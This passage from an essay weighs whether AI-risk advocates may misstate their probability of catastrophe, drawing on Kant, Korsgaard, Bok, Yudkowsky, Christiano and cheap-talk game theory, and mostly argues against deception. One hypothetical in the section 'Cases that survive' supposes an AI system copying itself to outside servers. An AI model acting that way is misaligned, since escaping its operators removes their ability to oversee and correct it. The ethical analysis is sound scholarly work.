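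Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. One method is to demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. A second method is to discuss the plan and vote on it, but this works badly for a lie because everyone consulted could expose it. A third method is to imagine the vote and act only if most of the others would approve. An advocate can do that in secret, but she has to be honest with herself about what her colleagues would say.

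Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission to defend people who act alone. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that rational agents can allow for the curse, so people are wrong to treat it as a problem for every kind of agent. Neither reply gives much support to an advocate who lies about the probability. Ellsberg gave the public real documents and let people judge for themselves, whereas she gives them a false number. Someone who properly allowed for the curse would also be warier of lying.

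A group of experts who agree to understate the danger has the opposite difficulty. Any member can wreck the plan by telling the truth.

### Hodgson, Lewis and the listener who knows

All of this assumes that listeners take the number at face value. In 1967 the philosopher D. H. Hodgson concluded that perfectly rational act-utilitarians, who judge each act separately by its results, couldn't communicate if they all knew that the others reasoned in the same way. *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (Piper, 1978) sets out the circle behind this claim, which can be applied to speech. The speaker has reason to tell the truth only if the listener will believe it, because otherwise it does no good. But the listener has reason to believe it only if the speaker has reason to tell the truth, so neither has a reason that doesn't depend on the other's.

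David Lewis replied to Hodgson in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972) with an example about two act-utilitarians in separate rooms. Each can press a red button or a green one, and things go well only if both press the same colour. One tells the other that he has pressed red. On Hodgson's view, the listener learns nothing. According to Lewis's abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson's mistake was to assume that the two can reason only from the premises he listed. They may also know that each of them tells the truth whenever it is best for the other to have true beliefs. The listener can then believe the message and press red, so sending a true message was best.

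Piper objects that Lewis has assumed the practice of truthfulness whose possibility Hodgson denied. That may be a fair objection to Lewis's answer to Hodgson's puzzle, but Lewis has the stronger argument about real people, because they learn to trust speech long before they take up a moral theory. However, his solution depends on the speaker wanting the listener to have a true belief. The people with the buttons always want that, but an advocate who believes the probability of AI catastrophe is 5% and thinks the public ought to believe it is 20% does not. Listeners who know how she reasons can trust her directions to the station, but not the probability she gives them.

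An advocate's good intentions are not enough to make her stated probability trustworthy. Singer replied to Hodgson that people in an ideal utilitarian society would lack the usual motives for lying, such as self-interest and malice. Piper countered that benevolence would often give them a motive to lie and that paternalism might flourish. In the 2023 interview, Singer said that if nearly everyone were a utilitarian, people could trust each other to do the most good. But someone who wants to know a probability needs an accurate answer, which a speaker who wants to do good may not give.

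Caplan drew this kind of conclusion about Singer. In a debate between them, Singer proposed giving about 10% of income, much less than he had once demanded. Caplan then came across the defence of esoteric morality, and in *Singer and the Noble Lie* he called it "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. Singer later agreed that promoting 10% would be an example of esoteric morality if it raised more money, but said he hadn't endorsed that guideline for some years and now recommended a sliding scale reaching a third of income for the highest earners. Whether or not Caplan was right about the debate, Singer's public defence of useful deception had given Caplan a reason to doubt what Singer said on another subject.

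### Cases that survive

A consequentialist can still defend stating some false probabilities. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system is copying itself to outside servers. Disconnecting it would set work back by an hour. The only person who can do so is a night guard, who demands to know the odds and won't act unless they sound high. The engineer says 50%. A consequentialist can defend this lie because the precaution is well worth taking at 5%, there is no time to explain why, and nobody else will rely on the number. The defense fails if the guard would have acted on a simple request to unplug the system.

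The argument for reporting a lower probability still holds in similar emergencies. An usher who thinks there is a 30% chance of fire might tell a crowd that it is almost certainly a false alarm while leading everyone out. The crowd still leaves, as it should, and does so more safely.

Sidgwick's voter also has a counterpart in an employee whose AI company asks for staff members' p(doom) so that it can dismiss the worried ones. An employee who gives a falsely low number misleads someone who means to misuse the answer, and if such answers become worthless, the company can no longer use them to identify worried employees. Employees could defend this exception to honesty openly, as the voter could. But lying would do harm if the company also used the answers to decide how much to spend on safety.

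A public campaign built on an overstated or understated p(doom) has few of these features. It goes on for years, reaches people who will use the number for other decisions, and involves many speakers who depend on each other's credibility. A consequentialist can't rule out that such a lie would do more good than harm. But the advocate would need good evidence that the lie was unlikely to be exposed and that an honest argument would fail, and she couldn't show her reasoning to anyone who didn't already know about the lie.

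## Rules against misreporting and the hard cases they face

An advocate who follows a rule against misreporting doesn't have to judge whether a lie would help, a judgment she has a motive to get wrong. But the rule may forbid the rare lie that would help.

Three cases show how the proposed rules differ. In the first, overstatement, an advocate who believes the chance of AI catastrophe is 5% says on the radio that it is 30% so that listeners will act. In the second, understatement, an advocate who believes the chance is 30% tells a parliamentary committee that it is 5% so that its members will take her seriously. In the third, selective emphasis, an advocate who believes the chance is 5% gives no number of her own. She accurately quotes scientists, but only the most worried ones, and listeners conclude that she believes the chance is about 30%.

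### What a speaker owes the listener

Immanuel Kant defended the strictest rule. The French writer Benjamin Constant had accused "a German philosopher" of thinking it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether a friend is hiding in one's house. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant accepted the charge. He argued that people have an unconditional duty to be truthful in any statement they can't avoid making. Even a lie to the murderer, he thought, wrongs humanity, because it makes declarations less believable and so weakens every right that rests on a contract. Kant also held the liar responsible for whatever follows. If the liar says the friend isn't home, but the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the murderer meets him in the street, the liar can justly be blamed for his death.

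Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. Kant's ethical writings of the 1790s instead treat truthfulness as a duty that speakers owe to themselves, because lying corrupts the liar.

Kant judged a lie by what the speaker believes, so an advocate who believes p(doom) is 5% and says 30% has lied, even if 30% turns out to be the better estimate. But the duty of truthfulness he defends covers only statements that the speaker can't avoid. Timmermann explains that the murderer forces the householder to answer by threatening to kill him too. An advocate who is asked for a probability in a radio interview is free to decline.

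The philosopher Christine Korsgaard found a better argument in Kant's principle that people should treat each other as ends and never merely as means. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that people can agree to play a part in someone's plan only if they know what is going on and have some power to stop it. Lying deprives them of that knowledge, as force deprives them of that power. A liar works out which statement will produce the desired choice and so "treats someone's reason as a tool". An advocate who says 30% because 5% wouldn't move her listeners does this, as does one who says 5% to keep a committee calm. Korsgaard makes the same objection to withholding something, or emphasising one part of a story, to be sure of getting the desired reaction.

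Korsgaard permits a lie to the murderer if he conceals his purpose, since he is trying to use the householder's honesty as a tool and the householder may resist. This permission depends on the murderer's methods, not on how bad his aims are. An advocate who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone is therefore not permitted to lie to them for that reason alone, and she has even less excuse for lying to a public that hasn't tried to deceive her.

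Korsgaard's argument faces a problem when a murderer openly announces what he wants. She advises refusing to answer him, but he may then search the house and kill the friend. Similarly, an honest advocate might respect every voter's reason and still see them choose a policy that ends in extinction. On Korsgaard's account, someone who has appealed honestly to other people's reason is not responsible for what those people decide. But this does not help children, who would die without having had a vote.

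The philosopher Sissela Bok permitted more lies than Kant did, but wanted people to be able to defend them openly. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, Stein's adaptation of her method for counsellors, has the counsellor first look for a truthful alternative and take it if one exists. If none exists, the counsellor weighs the moral arguments for and against the lie, then considers how the public would react on learning that someone in these circumstances had chosen to lie.

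Advocates can seldom justify misreporting a probability, because they can nearly always state their real estimate, explain why it is uncertain or decline to give one. An advocate who had none of these options would still have to imagine announcing, "We say 30% when we believe 5%, because you wouldn't act on 5%." Few people would accept that. They might forgive an usher who plays down a fire to get a crowd out safely, but a committee setting policy for years needs the real figure.

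This test requires the advocate to imagine the public's reaction, and if she is sure of her cause, she will probably imagine a public that agrees with her. She could instead ask real people, without revealing her own estimate, whether experts may ever shade such numbers.

Bok also thought of lying as a way of taking power from others. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of her book, explains that a lie robs people of knowledge and therefore of the power to make an informed choice. This leads to a democratic argument that an advocate owes her real estimate of p(doom) to the people she asks to bear the burdens of a policy.

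Suppose a halt to AI development would cost each household $1,000 and halve the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 30%, a household pays about $67 for each percentage point of risk removed. If it is 5%, the price is $400. Some voters would accept the lower price but not the higher one. An advocate who says 30% but believes 5% wins their support by implying a price she thinks is too low. If she instead believes 30% and says 5%, she hides what she considers a good deal. Selective emphasis misleads voters about the price as much as overstatement does if it leaves them believing the same figure.

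An opponent could reply that the argument protects only voters, while voters who refuse to pay also put foreigners and future generations at risk, and neither group can vote. But that reply would leave the choice to whichever expert was most willing to lie. It would also justify deceiving voters about any policy with effects abroad or in the future, including most decisions about war, debt and the climate.

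### Reasons to distrust one's own case for lying

The rules so far protect the listener, but in his 2008 essay "Ethical Injunctions", Yudkowsky argued for rules that protect people from their own reasoning. An ethical injunction forbids an act even when it seems right. If someone concludes that murdering an innocent person or robbing a bank would save the world, they are more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception.

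He gave two reasons. The first is that people run on "corrupted hardware", meaning their brains tend to find noble justifications for what benefits them. The second is that some acts usually go well but occasionally go disastrously wrong, for reasons the person deciding hadn't considered.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose an advocate is tempted to lie 1,000 times, and lying would help on 10 of those occasions. She recognises 9 of the 10, but she also mistakenly approves a tenth of the 990 harmful lies, which is 99. About 92% of the 108 lies she approves are therefore mistakes, even though she judges nine in ten cases correctly.

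She might reply that she can allow for this error rate and lie only when the case is overwhelming. Yudkowsky answered that reasoning about one's own errors can be corrupted too. He had noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for looser rules. Some had told him, "You should lie about the Singularity" (the arrival of AI far beyond human intelligence), because it would win him more support. He thought they had no idea of the risks. For example, they never mentioned that a liar has to tell further lies to protect the first from every truth that might expose it.

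The argument depends on helpful lies being rare. If half of the 1,000 lies would help, the same advocate would approve 450 good ones and 50 bad ones, so only 10% of the lies she approved would be mistakes. Nobody has counted how many such lies help, but the poor record of noble lies suggests that few do. It is also hard to decide which rules deserve this protection, since a cult could use the same reasoning to defend a rule against ever questioning its leader.

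Yudkowsky did not call for an absolute ban. He described the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid, who boarded a ferry in the Second World War to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany wanted for nuclear research. When a watchman found the saboteurs, Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid decided not to warn him. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank, and Yudkowsky wrote that he could not say a word against the decision.

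An advocate can also doubt her moral theory. She might lean towards consequentialism but think there is a 20% chance that lying is seriously wrong whatever its results. Philosophers including William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed averaging an act's value under different moral theories, weighted by one's confidence in each. If a lie has a value of +1 under consequentialism and −10 under the stricter view, the average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so she should tell the truth.

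The result depends on the −10 assigned to breaking the duty, and there is no agreed scale for comparing a broken duty with lives saved. If the lie scored +100 under consequentialism, the average would be +78. Giving the duty infinite weight doesn't solve the problem, because even a one-in-a-million credence in the duty would then decide every case, and so would an equally small credence in a theory that required the lie. Moral uncertainty therefore matters most when the expected benefit of lying is small or doubtful, as it usually is with p(doom).

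This argument is also weaker against selective emphasis than against false numbers. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* notes that some moralists have claimed that all lying is wrong, but none that all deception is. Kant, as Korsgaard reads him, is nearly an exception. Still, an advocate who gives some credence to each of the main moral theories will find that more of them absolutely forbid stating a false number than absolutely forbid a misleading choice of true facts.

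### Honesty about the exceptions

Yudkowsky (2018) returned to the subject ten years later in *Meta-Honesty*, starting from the rule he had grown up with. He calls it the wizard's code, after Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, in which wizards may withhold the truth or tell it subtly but never say anything false. The code forbids a statement that the speaker believes is false if listeners will go on thinking the speaker believes it, so jokes are allowed. He values the code because it lets other people rely on what he says, and because checking whether each sentence is literally true helps him notice his own small self-deceptions.

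But he had never urged anyone else to adopt the rule. It suits people who can quickly think of a true answer to "How are you?" on a terrible day. He would also break it to save Jews hiding in his attic from the Gestapo, so it can't be a complete account of honesty.

One way to keep the code in such cases is to say "I can't confirm or deny that". This conceals a secret only if the speaker also says it when there is nothing to hide. Someone who might one day shelter a fugitive would have to refuse every casual question about what he did last night, because refusing only after he had sheltered one would give him away. There are too many possible secrets for anyone to live like that, and the police would search his house even if he refused to answer. The method does work on narrow subjects where people expect it, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons.

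An advocate can keep her personal p(doom) private by telling every interviewer that she never gives one. Unlike someone hiding a fugitive, whose house may be searched if she refuses to answer, the advocate can decline safely. But she needs to adopt the policy before her number becomes awkward. If she said 5% last year and refuses to answer this year, people will guess that her number has changed.

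For cases where silence isn't enough, *Meta-Honesty* proposes that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and that they answer frankly when asked in what circumstances they would lie. These questions must stay hypothetical so that nobody can use them to extract a secret. A speaker may decline a question that comes too close to a secret, but she may never lie about when she would lie.

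Under this rule, a journalist could ask an advocate, "Would you ever state a probability you didn't believe if you thought it would save lives?" If she says yes, the journalist knows that her figures may not be what she believes. If she says no and follows the rule, the probability she states is the one she believes.

Yudkowsky stresses that the rule is "not an escape hatch" that makes lying acceptable as long as one is honest about when one would lie. Before lying, a speaker should ask whether she would publicly defend her situation as one in which even an unusually honest person ought to lie, to people who had never heard of meta-honesty. The householder facing the Gestapo can do that, but an advocate who says 30% to win support for a bill almost certainly can't, even if she has written on her website that she sometimes exaggerates for a good cause.

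But the standard of an "unusually honest person" is vague. Yudkowsky borrows the economist Robin Hanson's point that people treat their own norms as obvious and don't notice that others have different ones. An advocate surrounded by colleagues who exaggerate may sincerely think that rounding 5% up to 10% is normal. Few radio listeners will ever ask her the hypothetical question, either. Yudkowsky also worried that the idea was too subtle and that people would hear it as the permission he had warned against.

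In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), Christiano chooses the action whose results he likes best, but he calculates those results as if his choice "causes everyone to know" that he is the kind of person who would make it. If listeners knew that an advocate says 30% when she believes 5%, they would read her 30% as 5%, and she would struggle to convince them if she ever did come to believe 30%. The same would happen if they knew that she understated the risk or picked only the most alarming facts.

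Real listeners don't have this knowledge, so the pretence needs a justification. Christiano's is that a habit of deception affects how people judge someone, whether they go by past behaviour, reputation, tone and body language, how similar people behave, or reasoning about what that person would do.

He also thinks that lies that are unlikely to be caught are less safe than they look. Suppose people have a 50% chance of catching a lie, and withdraw 10 units of trust if they do. If their chance were only 5%, they would catch a tenth as many lies and treat each one as much stronger evidence about the speaker. They might then withdraw 100 units, so the expected loss would be 5 units in both cases.

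The earlier formula for an exaggeration's effect on a policy, 4 − 14e, assumed that exposure does the same damage no matter how unlikely it was. If Christiano is right, the formula made hard-to-detect lies look too attractive, and lies about one's own credence are among the hardest to detect. He gives reasons but no measurements, so the exact tenfold increase is a guess.

Christiano's rule has an exception. He says he will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal the secret. That exception could cover the employee whose company wants to identify worried staff, but not an advocate who could tell the radio presenter that she doesn't give numbers.

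The reasoning behind this sort of integrity may also make people trust it less. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* observes that someone who abhors lying is easier to trust than someone who only wants to avoid a reputation for it. About six years after his essay, Christiano commented that his attempts to justify such norms purely by their consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error". He still endorsed the rule and had become more sympathetic to other moral reasons for following it.

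### True statements that mislead

The wizard's code allows an advocate to leave her audience believing 30% as long as every sentence she says is true. Three anonymous contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, tried to close this gap in *Deep Honesty* (2024). They call not saying things one knows to be false "shallow honesty". Deep honesty means explaining what one believes and trusting listeners to decide how to respond. One of their examples of shallow honesty is searching for the message that makes people most concerned about AI risk, instead of the one that best explains one's own concerns.

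They argue that listeners can trust a shallowly honest speaker only shallowly, because they still have to work out what she really thinks. They also apply the "winner's curse", the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the item's worth. A speaker who compares ten messages and picks the one she expects to work best has probably overestimated its effect. If she explains her real view instead, her listeners can use what they know, which may include something she has missed.

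Under deep honesty, a speaker may avoid a topic if she says she is doing so, but she may not knowingly let people draw important false conclusions without warning them. The advocate who quotes only worried scientists could meet this standard by adding, "I've chosen the most alarmed people I could find, and my own estimate is about 5%."

The table compares how the rules apply to the three cases.

| Rule | Says 30%, believes 5% | Says 5%, believes 30% | True facts, false impression |
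|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the listener's reason | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bok's publicity test | Fails | Fails, except perhaps in a brief emergency | Fails if the audience would object to the selection |
| Democratic argument | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ethical injunction against lying | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the injunction also covers misleading |
| Moral uncertainty | Counts against it | Counts against it | Counts against it less strongly |
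| Literal truth | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Meta-honesty | Forbidden unless publicly defensible | Forbidden unless publicly defensible | Sometimes allowed, but the speaker must admit to the practice if asked |
| Integrity for consequentialists | Usually ruled out | Usually ruled out | Usually ruled out |
| Deep honesty | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Following a norm as strict as deep honesty has disadvantages. A commenter on the post pointed out that a candid applicant for funding will lose to overconfident ones unless funders reward candour, and an advocate who explains her doubts may similarly lose airtime. The post also allows people to be less open with audiences who would misuse what they hear. It describes judging who those audiences are as hazardous, and one of its authors admits to having got it badly wrong. An advocate could use this exception to excuse a great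 deal of spin by classing every sceptical politician as hostile.

Defenders of the literal-truth rule can say that it at least lets listeners protect themselves. If someone asks the selective advocate for her own estimate, she has to say 5% or refuse to answer, whereas a liar would say 30%. But most people who hear her on the radio can't ask her anything. Reducing Suffering's *Why Honesty Is a Good Policy* takes a less definite view, arguing that outright lying for an altruistic cause is almost never wise but that omission comes in "shades of gray".

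Speakers who rely on exact wording may also be less truthful than they think. In 1794 Kant promised King Friedrich Wilhelm II, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", to give no more public lectures on religion. Commentators have taken the phrase to mean that he was free to lecture on religion again once the king died. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that the phrase didn't limit the promise. A guarantee made "as your devoted fan" that some guitar strings won't break still holds if the devotion ends. Sorensen concludes that Kant made a lying promise. The advocate who answers a question about extinction with her probability of AI takeover relies on the same kind of private reservation.

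*Meta-Honesty* also cites evidence that listeners may not share the wizard's preference for silence over lying. In seven experiments with 3,883 participants, researchers compared how communicators and listeners judged kind lies and omissions. Communicators thought more about the downsides for themselves, such as guilt at breaking a moral rule, and often considered omissions more ethical than kind lies. Listeners cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them, and often considered kind lies more ethical. Yudkowsky wondered whether his code was benefiting anyone else or merely letting him feel ethical.

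This result is compatible with other research that seems to conflict with it. Medical Xpress' *Children, as well as adults, are more lenient towards 'lies of omission'* (2021) reports a study led by Hajimu Hayashi of Kobe University, in which both children and adults judged deceptive silence less harshly than a spoken lie. A person can think silence less wrong in general and still prefer a comforting lie when it is meant to benefit her.

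Neither result gives much support to an advocate who says 30% but believes 5%, since she frightens her listeners and asks them to pay for something. An understatement meant to spare people anxiety comes closest to a kind lie. Emma Levine, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who worked on the experiments about silence, says most people would accept that a lie benefits someone who can do nothing with the truth. But people who learn that an expert puts the risk at 30% can vote, protest or change careers. Levine adds that even a kind lie makes listeners less likely to believe what the liar says later, although it can increase their trust in the liar's good intentions.

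The findings are a better argument against unexplained silence. In Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine suggested that a medical technician who saw an abnormal kidney could have told the patient that it did not look as expected, and that a trusted physician would interpret the result and explain the next steps. She said people forget where others' minds go during silence. An advocate who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% and fears causing despair could similarly give the number and then explain what might still lower it.

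## Models of how listeners respond to a speaker with a motive

Under Christiano's rule, speakers imagine that everyone knows what kind of person they are. Game theorists have studied a similar situation, in which listeners know what a speaker wants from them and interpret her words accordingly. Adjusting a statement for the speaker's suspected motive is called discounting. It partly protects listeners from exaggeration, but also leads them to disbelieve people who are telling the truth.

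### Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that the speaker gives up nothing to send and that nobody can verify. Most statements of p(doom) come close to this. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Wolitzky (2024) works through its simplest version in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT.

Suppose an advocate knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a minister considers every value equally likely. After hearing from the advocate, the minister chooses how strongly to respond, on the same scale. He wants the response to match the danger, and his loss is the square of the difference between them. The advocate wants the response to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, here 0.1, and her loss is the square of the response's distance from that ideal. The minister knows about her bias.

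If the minister believed every number the advocate gave, she would add 0.1 to each. He would realise this and subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and he would subtract 0.2 instead. They can't settle on a system in which she reports the exact danger and he believes her.

A cruder system can work. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other when the danger reaches a cut-off c. On hearing "low", the minister knows that the danger is between 0 and c, so his best response is the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "high", his best response is (1 + c)/2. For the system to be stable, an advocate who sees a danger of exactly c must not care which word she uses. Her ideal response, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between his two responses:

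c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. The minister learns only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and he responds with 0.15 or 0.65.

The advocate still wants more action than the listener does, but she no longer gains by exaggerating, because the only exaggeration available would miss her goal by more than the truth does. If the danger is 0.2, she wants a response of 0.3. Saying "low" truthfully gets her 0.15, which is 0.15 too weak, while saying "high" gets her 0.65, which is 0.35 too strong.

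With a bias of 0.1, she can credibly use at most two messages. With a bias of 0.01 she could use seven, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the minister would learn nothing from what she said. When she can use several messages, each covers a range 4b wider than the one below it, so her statements about small dangers are more precise than her statements about large ones. People can reasonably learn more from a known alarmist who says a danger is small than from one who says it is large. The pattern is reversed for a company spokesman who wants a weaker response, whose statements are more informative when he admits serious danger.

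The advocate's bias doesn't raise the minister's average response. He responds with 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average danger. Both would do better if she could bind herself to report the exact danger, but she has no way to make him trust her numbers. If he could, her expected loss would fall from about 0.041 in the two-message system to 0.01, the square of her bias, and his would fall from about 0.031 to zero.

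Even the two-message system may not arise, because every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker therefore has no reason to be informative. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative system available, but their mathematics doesn't rule out a public that treats every p(doom) as noise.

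### Inflated claims and credulous listeners

In pure cheap talk, words mean whatever the two sides expect them to mean. The advocate could say "90%" to mean "above 0.3" without deceiving anyone, if the minister understood the code. The model therefore can't explain why people with a motive tend to exaggerate in a particular direction, as financial analysts do when they recommend shares that their employers are helping to sell. It can explain this if it is changed so that some listeners take statements literally, or so that lying leaves the speaker worse off.

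*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a speaker who addresses a crowd and cares about its average response. A share α of the crowd is credulous and believes whatever she says. The rest are sophisticated and work out what she really thinks. In the simplest version, she adds b/α to the truth, where b is how far above the truth she wants the average response to be.

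Suppose half the crowd is credulous and the bias is again 0.1, so she adds 0.2. If the danger is 0.2, she says 0.4. Sophisticated listeners subtract the 0.2 she added and respond correctly. Credulous listeners respond with 0.4, which is more than she wanted. The average response is 0.3, which is her ideal.

When some listeners are credulous, a biased speaker gets what she wants at their expense, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model her bias gains her nothing. She exaggerates more when fewer listeners are credulous, because she has to mislead each of them further to move the average.

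The result is different if she is talking to one minister who may or may not be credulous. If there is a 50% chance that he is, she still adds 0.2, but there is no second minister whose response offsets his. He will respond with either 0.4 or 0.2, when she wanted 0.3. If the chance that he is credulous falls to 10%, she has to exaggerate so much that she would be much better off if he knew the truth. An advocate may therefore gain more by exaggerating on the radio than in a private briefing, which fits the common suspicion that people are franker in private.

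In these calculations the speaker can inflate without limit, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a scale with a maximum. All the listeners are sophisticated, but lying harms the speaker, perhaps through guilt or the risk of a penalty, and the harm grows disproportionately with the size of the lie.

The table applies his formulas to an advocate with a bias of 0.1 whose penalty for lying is half the square of the difference between what she says and what she believes. It treats the danger she knows about as her credence, to match the terms used earlier.

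| Credence | What she says | What listeners infer | What they would infer if she told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 37% | 20% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 100% | 88% | 60% |

Up to a credence of about 76%, listeners can infer the speaker's credence exactly from her claim, so her exaggeration deceives nobody. Lying still has a downside for her, but she does it because if she alone told the truth, listeners would subtract an exaggeration that wasn't there. Speakers with credences above 76% all say 100%, since they can't claim more than that, and listeners can no longer distinguish someone who is fairly worried from someone who is certain.

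As speakers' reasons not to lie grow stronger, they exaggerate less and listeners discount their claims less, until almost everyone is nearly truthful. A norm against misreporting could therefore help even if some advocates broke it, provided it made lying more uncomfortable. People may already feel some of this discomfort. Kartik notes that players in laboratory games often reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts, though experiments of this kind, which Blume, Lai and Lim survey, seldom involve stakes as high as the fate of humanity.

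Kartik also lets speakers stay silent or give a range. If every speaker wants to seem as worried as possible, listeners can reasonably treat a range as its lowest value, since anyone with a higher number would have said so. "Between 5% and 40%" then counts as 5%, and silence counts as zero. This is a problem for the advice to decline to give a number or to admit uncertainty. But the inference depends on the model's assumption that speakers know the exact truth. An advocate may give a range because she doesn't know the exact probability, and a listener who takes it to mean 5% has misunderstood her.

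### What exaggeration costs honest speakers

Listeners usually hear from both honest people and exaggerators and can't tell them apart. Suppose they hear "20%" equally often from people who believe 20% and people who believe 5%. A rational listener who knows this will infer an average credence of 12.5%. He therefore takes the exaggerators to be two and a half times as worried as they are, and underestimates the honest speakers' credence by more than a third, even though they said exactly what they believed.

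Listeners may doubt sincere advocates even when most advocates are honest. Suppose 40 advocates believe the probability of catastrophe is 5% and 10 believe it is 20%. If 10 of the 40 exaggerate and say 20%, then 20 people say 20% and only half of them believe it. The other 40 advocates, 80% of the whole group, are honest, but listeners who discount the 20% figure because of the exaggerators also discount it from the 10 people who believe it.

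An honest advocate who notices this discount may be tempted to say 40% so that people will believe 20%. Each one who does so makes the remaining honest advocates less believable. If five of the 10 do it, listeners will hear "20%" from five people who mean it and 10 who don't, and the figure they should infer falls to 10%.

Understatement similarly harms speakers who aren't very worried. If half the people who say "5%" believe it and the other half believe 30% but fear ridicule, a rational listener who hears "5%" will infer 17.5%. A researcher who sincerely thinks the risk is 5% will then alarm people more than she intends.

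Listeners' suspicion of a motive hurts some honest speakers more than others. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which listeners don't know whether an analyst is unbiased or wants to push a share price up. When the bias is small, an unbiased analyst can convey bad news about a share precisely, because a biased one would have no reason to invent it, but can convey good news only in broad categories. Similarly, if listeners suspect people who talk about AI of wanting to sound alarming, they will believe an honest estimate of 2% more readily than an honest estimate of 40%, so the honest speakers with the most serious warning will have the most trouble conveying it.

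### Reputation when nobody sees the outcome

Someone who needs people to believe her again next year has a reason to be truthful now. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel modelled a listener who doesn't know whether a speaker is a friend or an enemy. Speakers benefit from being credible, and they become credible by giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy will tell the truth for a while. But at some point she gains more by telling a lie, even though it uses up her reputation.

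An advocate could be scrupulous for years about chip sales and test scores, then exaggerate the one probability she thinks matters most. A warning of extinction looks like an especially good time to do so, because the usual deterrent is losing influence afterwards, and that matters little to her if she believes this decision will settle everything. Her good record on smaller questions shows that she is competent, but it is weaker evidence of what she would say when the stakes are this high.

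A reputation for honesty also depends on listeners learning something they can compare with what the speaker said. Kartik and colleagues cite Olszewski's result that truth-telling is the only equilibrium when a speaker cares enough about seeming honest and the listener gets some independent evidence of what the speaker knew. Listeners rarely get such evidence about a p(doom), for the same reasons that it is hard to score.

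Records of honesty can be misleading when people rarely catch lies. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model an online seller of used phones who sometimes conceals faults. If she admits a fault, her honesty score rises. If she lies, it falls only when someone detects the lie. Let u be the share of faulty phones she lies about and γ the chance of detecting each lie. Her score then settles around

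(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

A seller who lies about half her faulty phones should have an honesty score of 50%. If buyers catch one lie in ten, her score is 91%, and if they catch one in a hundred, it is 99%. As detection becomes rarer, the score of anyone who is sometimes honest approaches 100%. An advocate could likewise build trust with visible concessions, such as admitting that a feared AI system turned out to be harmless, and lose almost none of it through exaggerations that nobody can expose.

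Buyers who know the detection rate can use it to correct the seller's score. In one example, the seller makes a sale 42% of the time when buyers take her score at face value, but only 30% of the time when they correct it. To correct an advocate's p(doom) in the same way, people would need to know how often advocates are caught misreporting their credences, and nobody has that figure.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin also found that when scores change slowly, building up trust and then exploiting it works no better than a steady mixture of truth and lies, but that these cycles did work better when demand was seasonal. The first finding may make Sobel's worry about speakers exploiting trust seem less serious. However, politics is similarly seasonal, since an advocate's credibility matters far more in the week of a crucial vote than in an ordinary week.

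A listener who never learns the truth can still discipline a speaker by counting her messages over many rounds, as Jain shows in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026). Suppose a government knows that about one in ten of the threats its adviser reviews is serious. If the adviser has already called 10 of the last 100 serious, the government treats her next "serious" as if she had said something milder, so she has to save the word for threats that deserve it.

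This depends on the government knowing roughly how many threats are serious, and there is no such base rate for human extinction. The adviser could also call AI serious and a pandemic minor when she believes the reverse. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) treats such lies as undetectable because they leave the overall frequency of each message unchanged. The government must also be willing to ignore a warning it believes because the quota is full. Jain makes this possible by permitting small departures from perfectly rational behaviour. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos found that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, repeating the conversation can't give the speaker the full benefit of being able to commit to honesty in advance.

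Listeners may also struggle to carry out a threat to stop listening. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers a listener with only one expert to consult. After catching her in a lie, he could punish her by ignoring her, but he would lose her information. Both would prefer to reconcile, and once the model allows for this, the listener can no longer achieve his best outcome. A parliamentary committee that relies on a handful of AI researchers is in a similar position, particularly if most of them work for the companies it is investigating.

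### Unknown motives and more than one question

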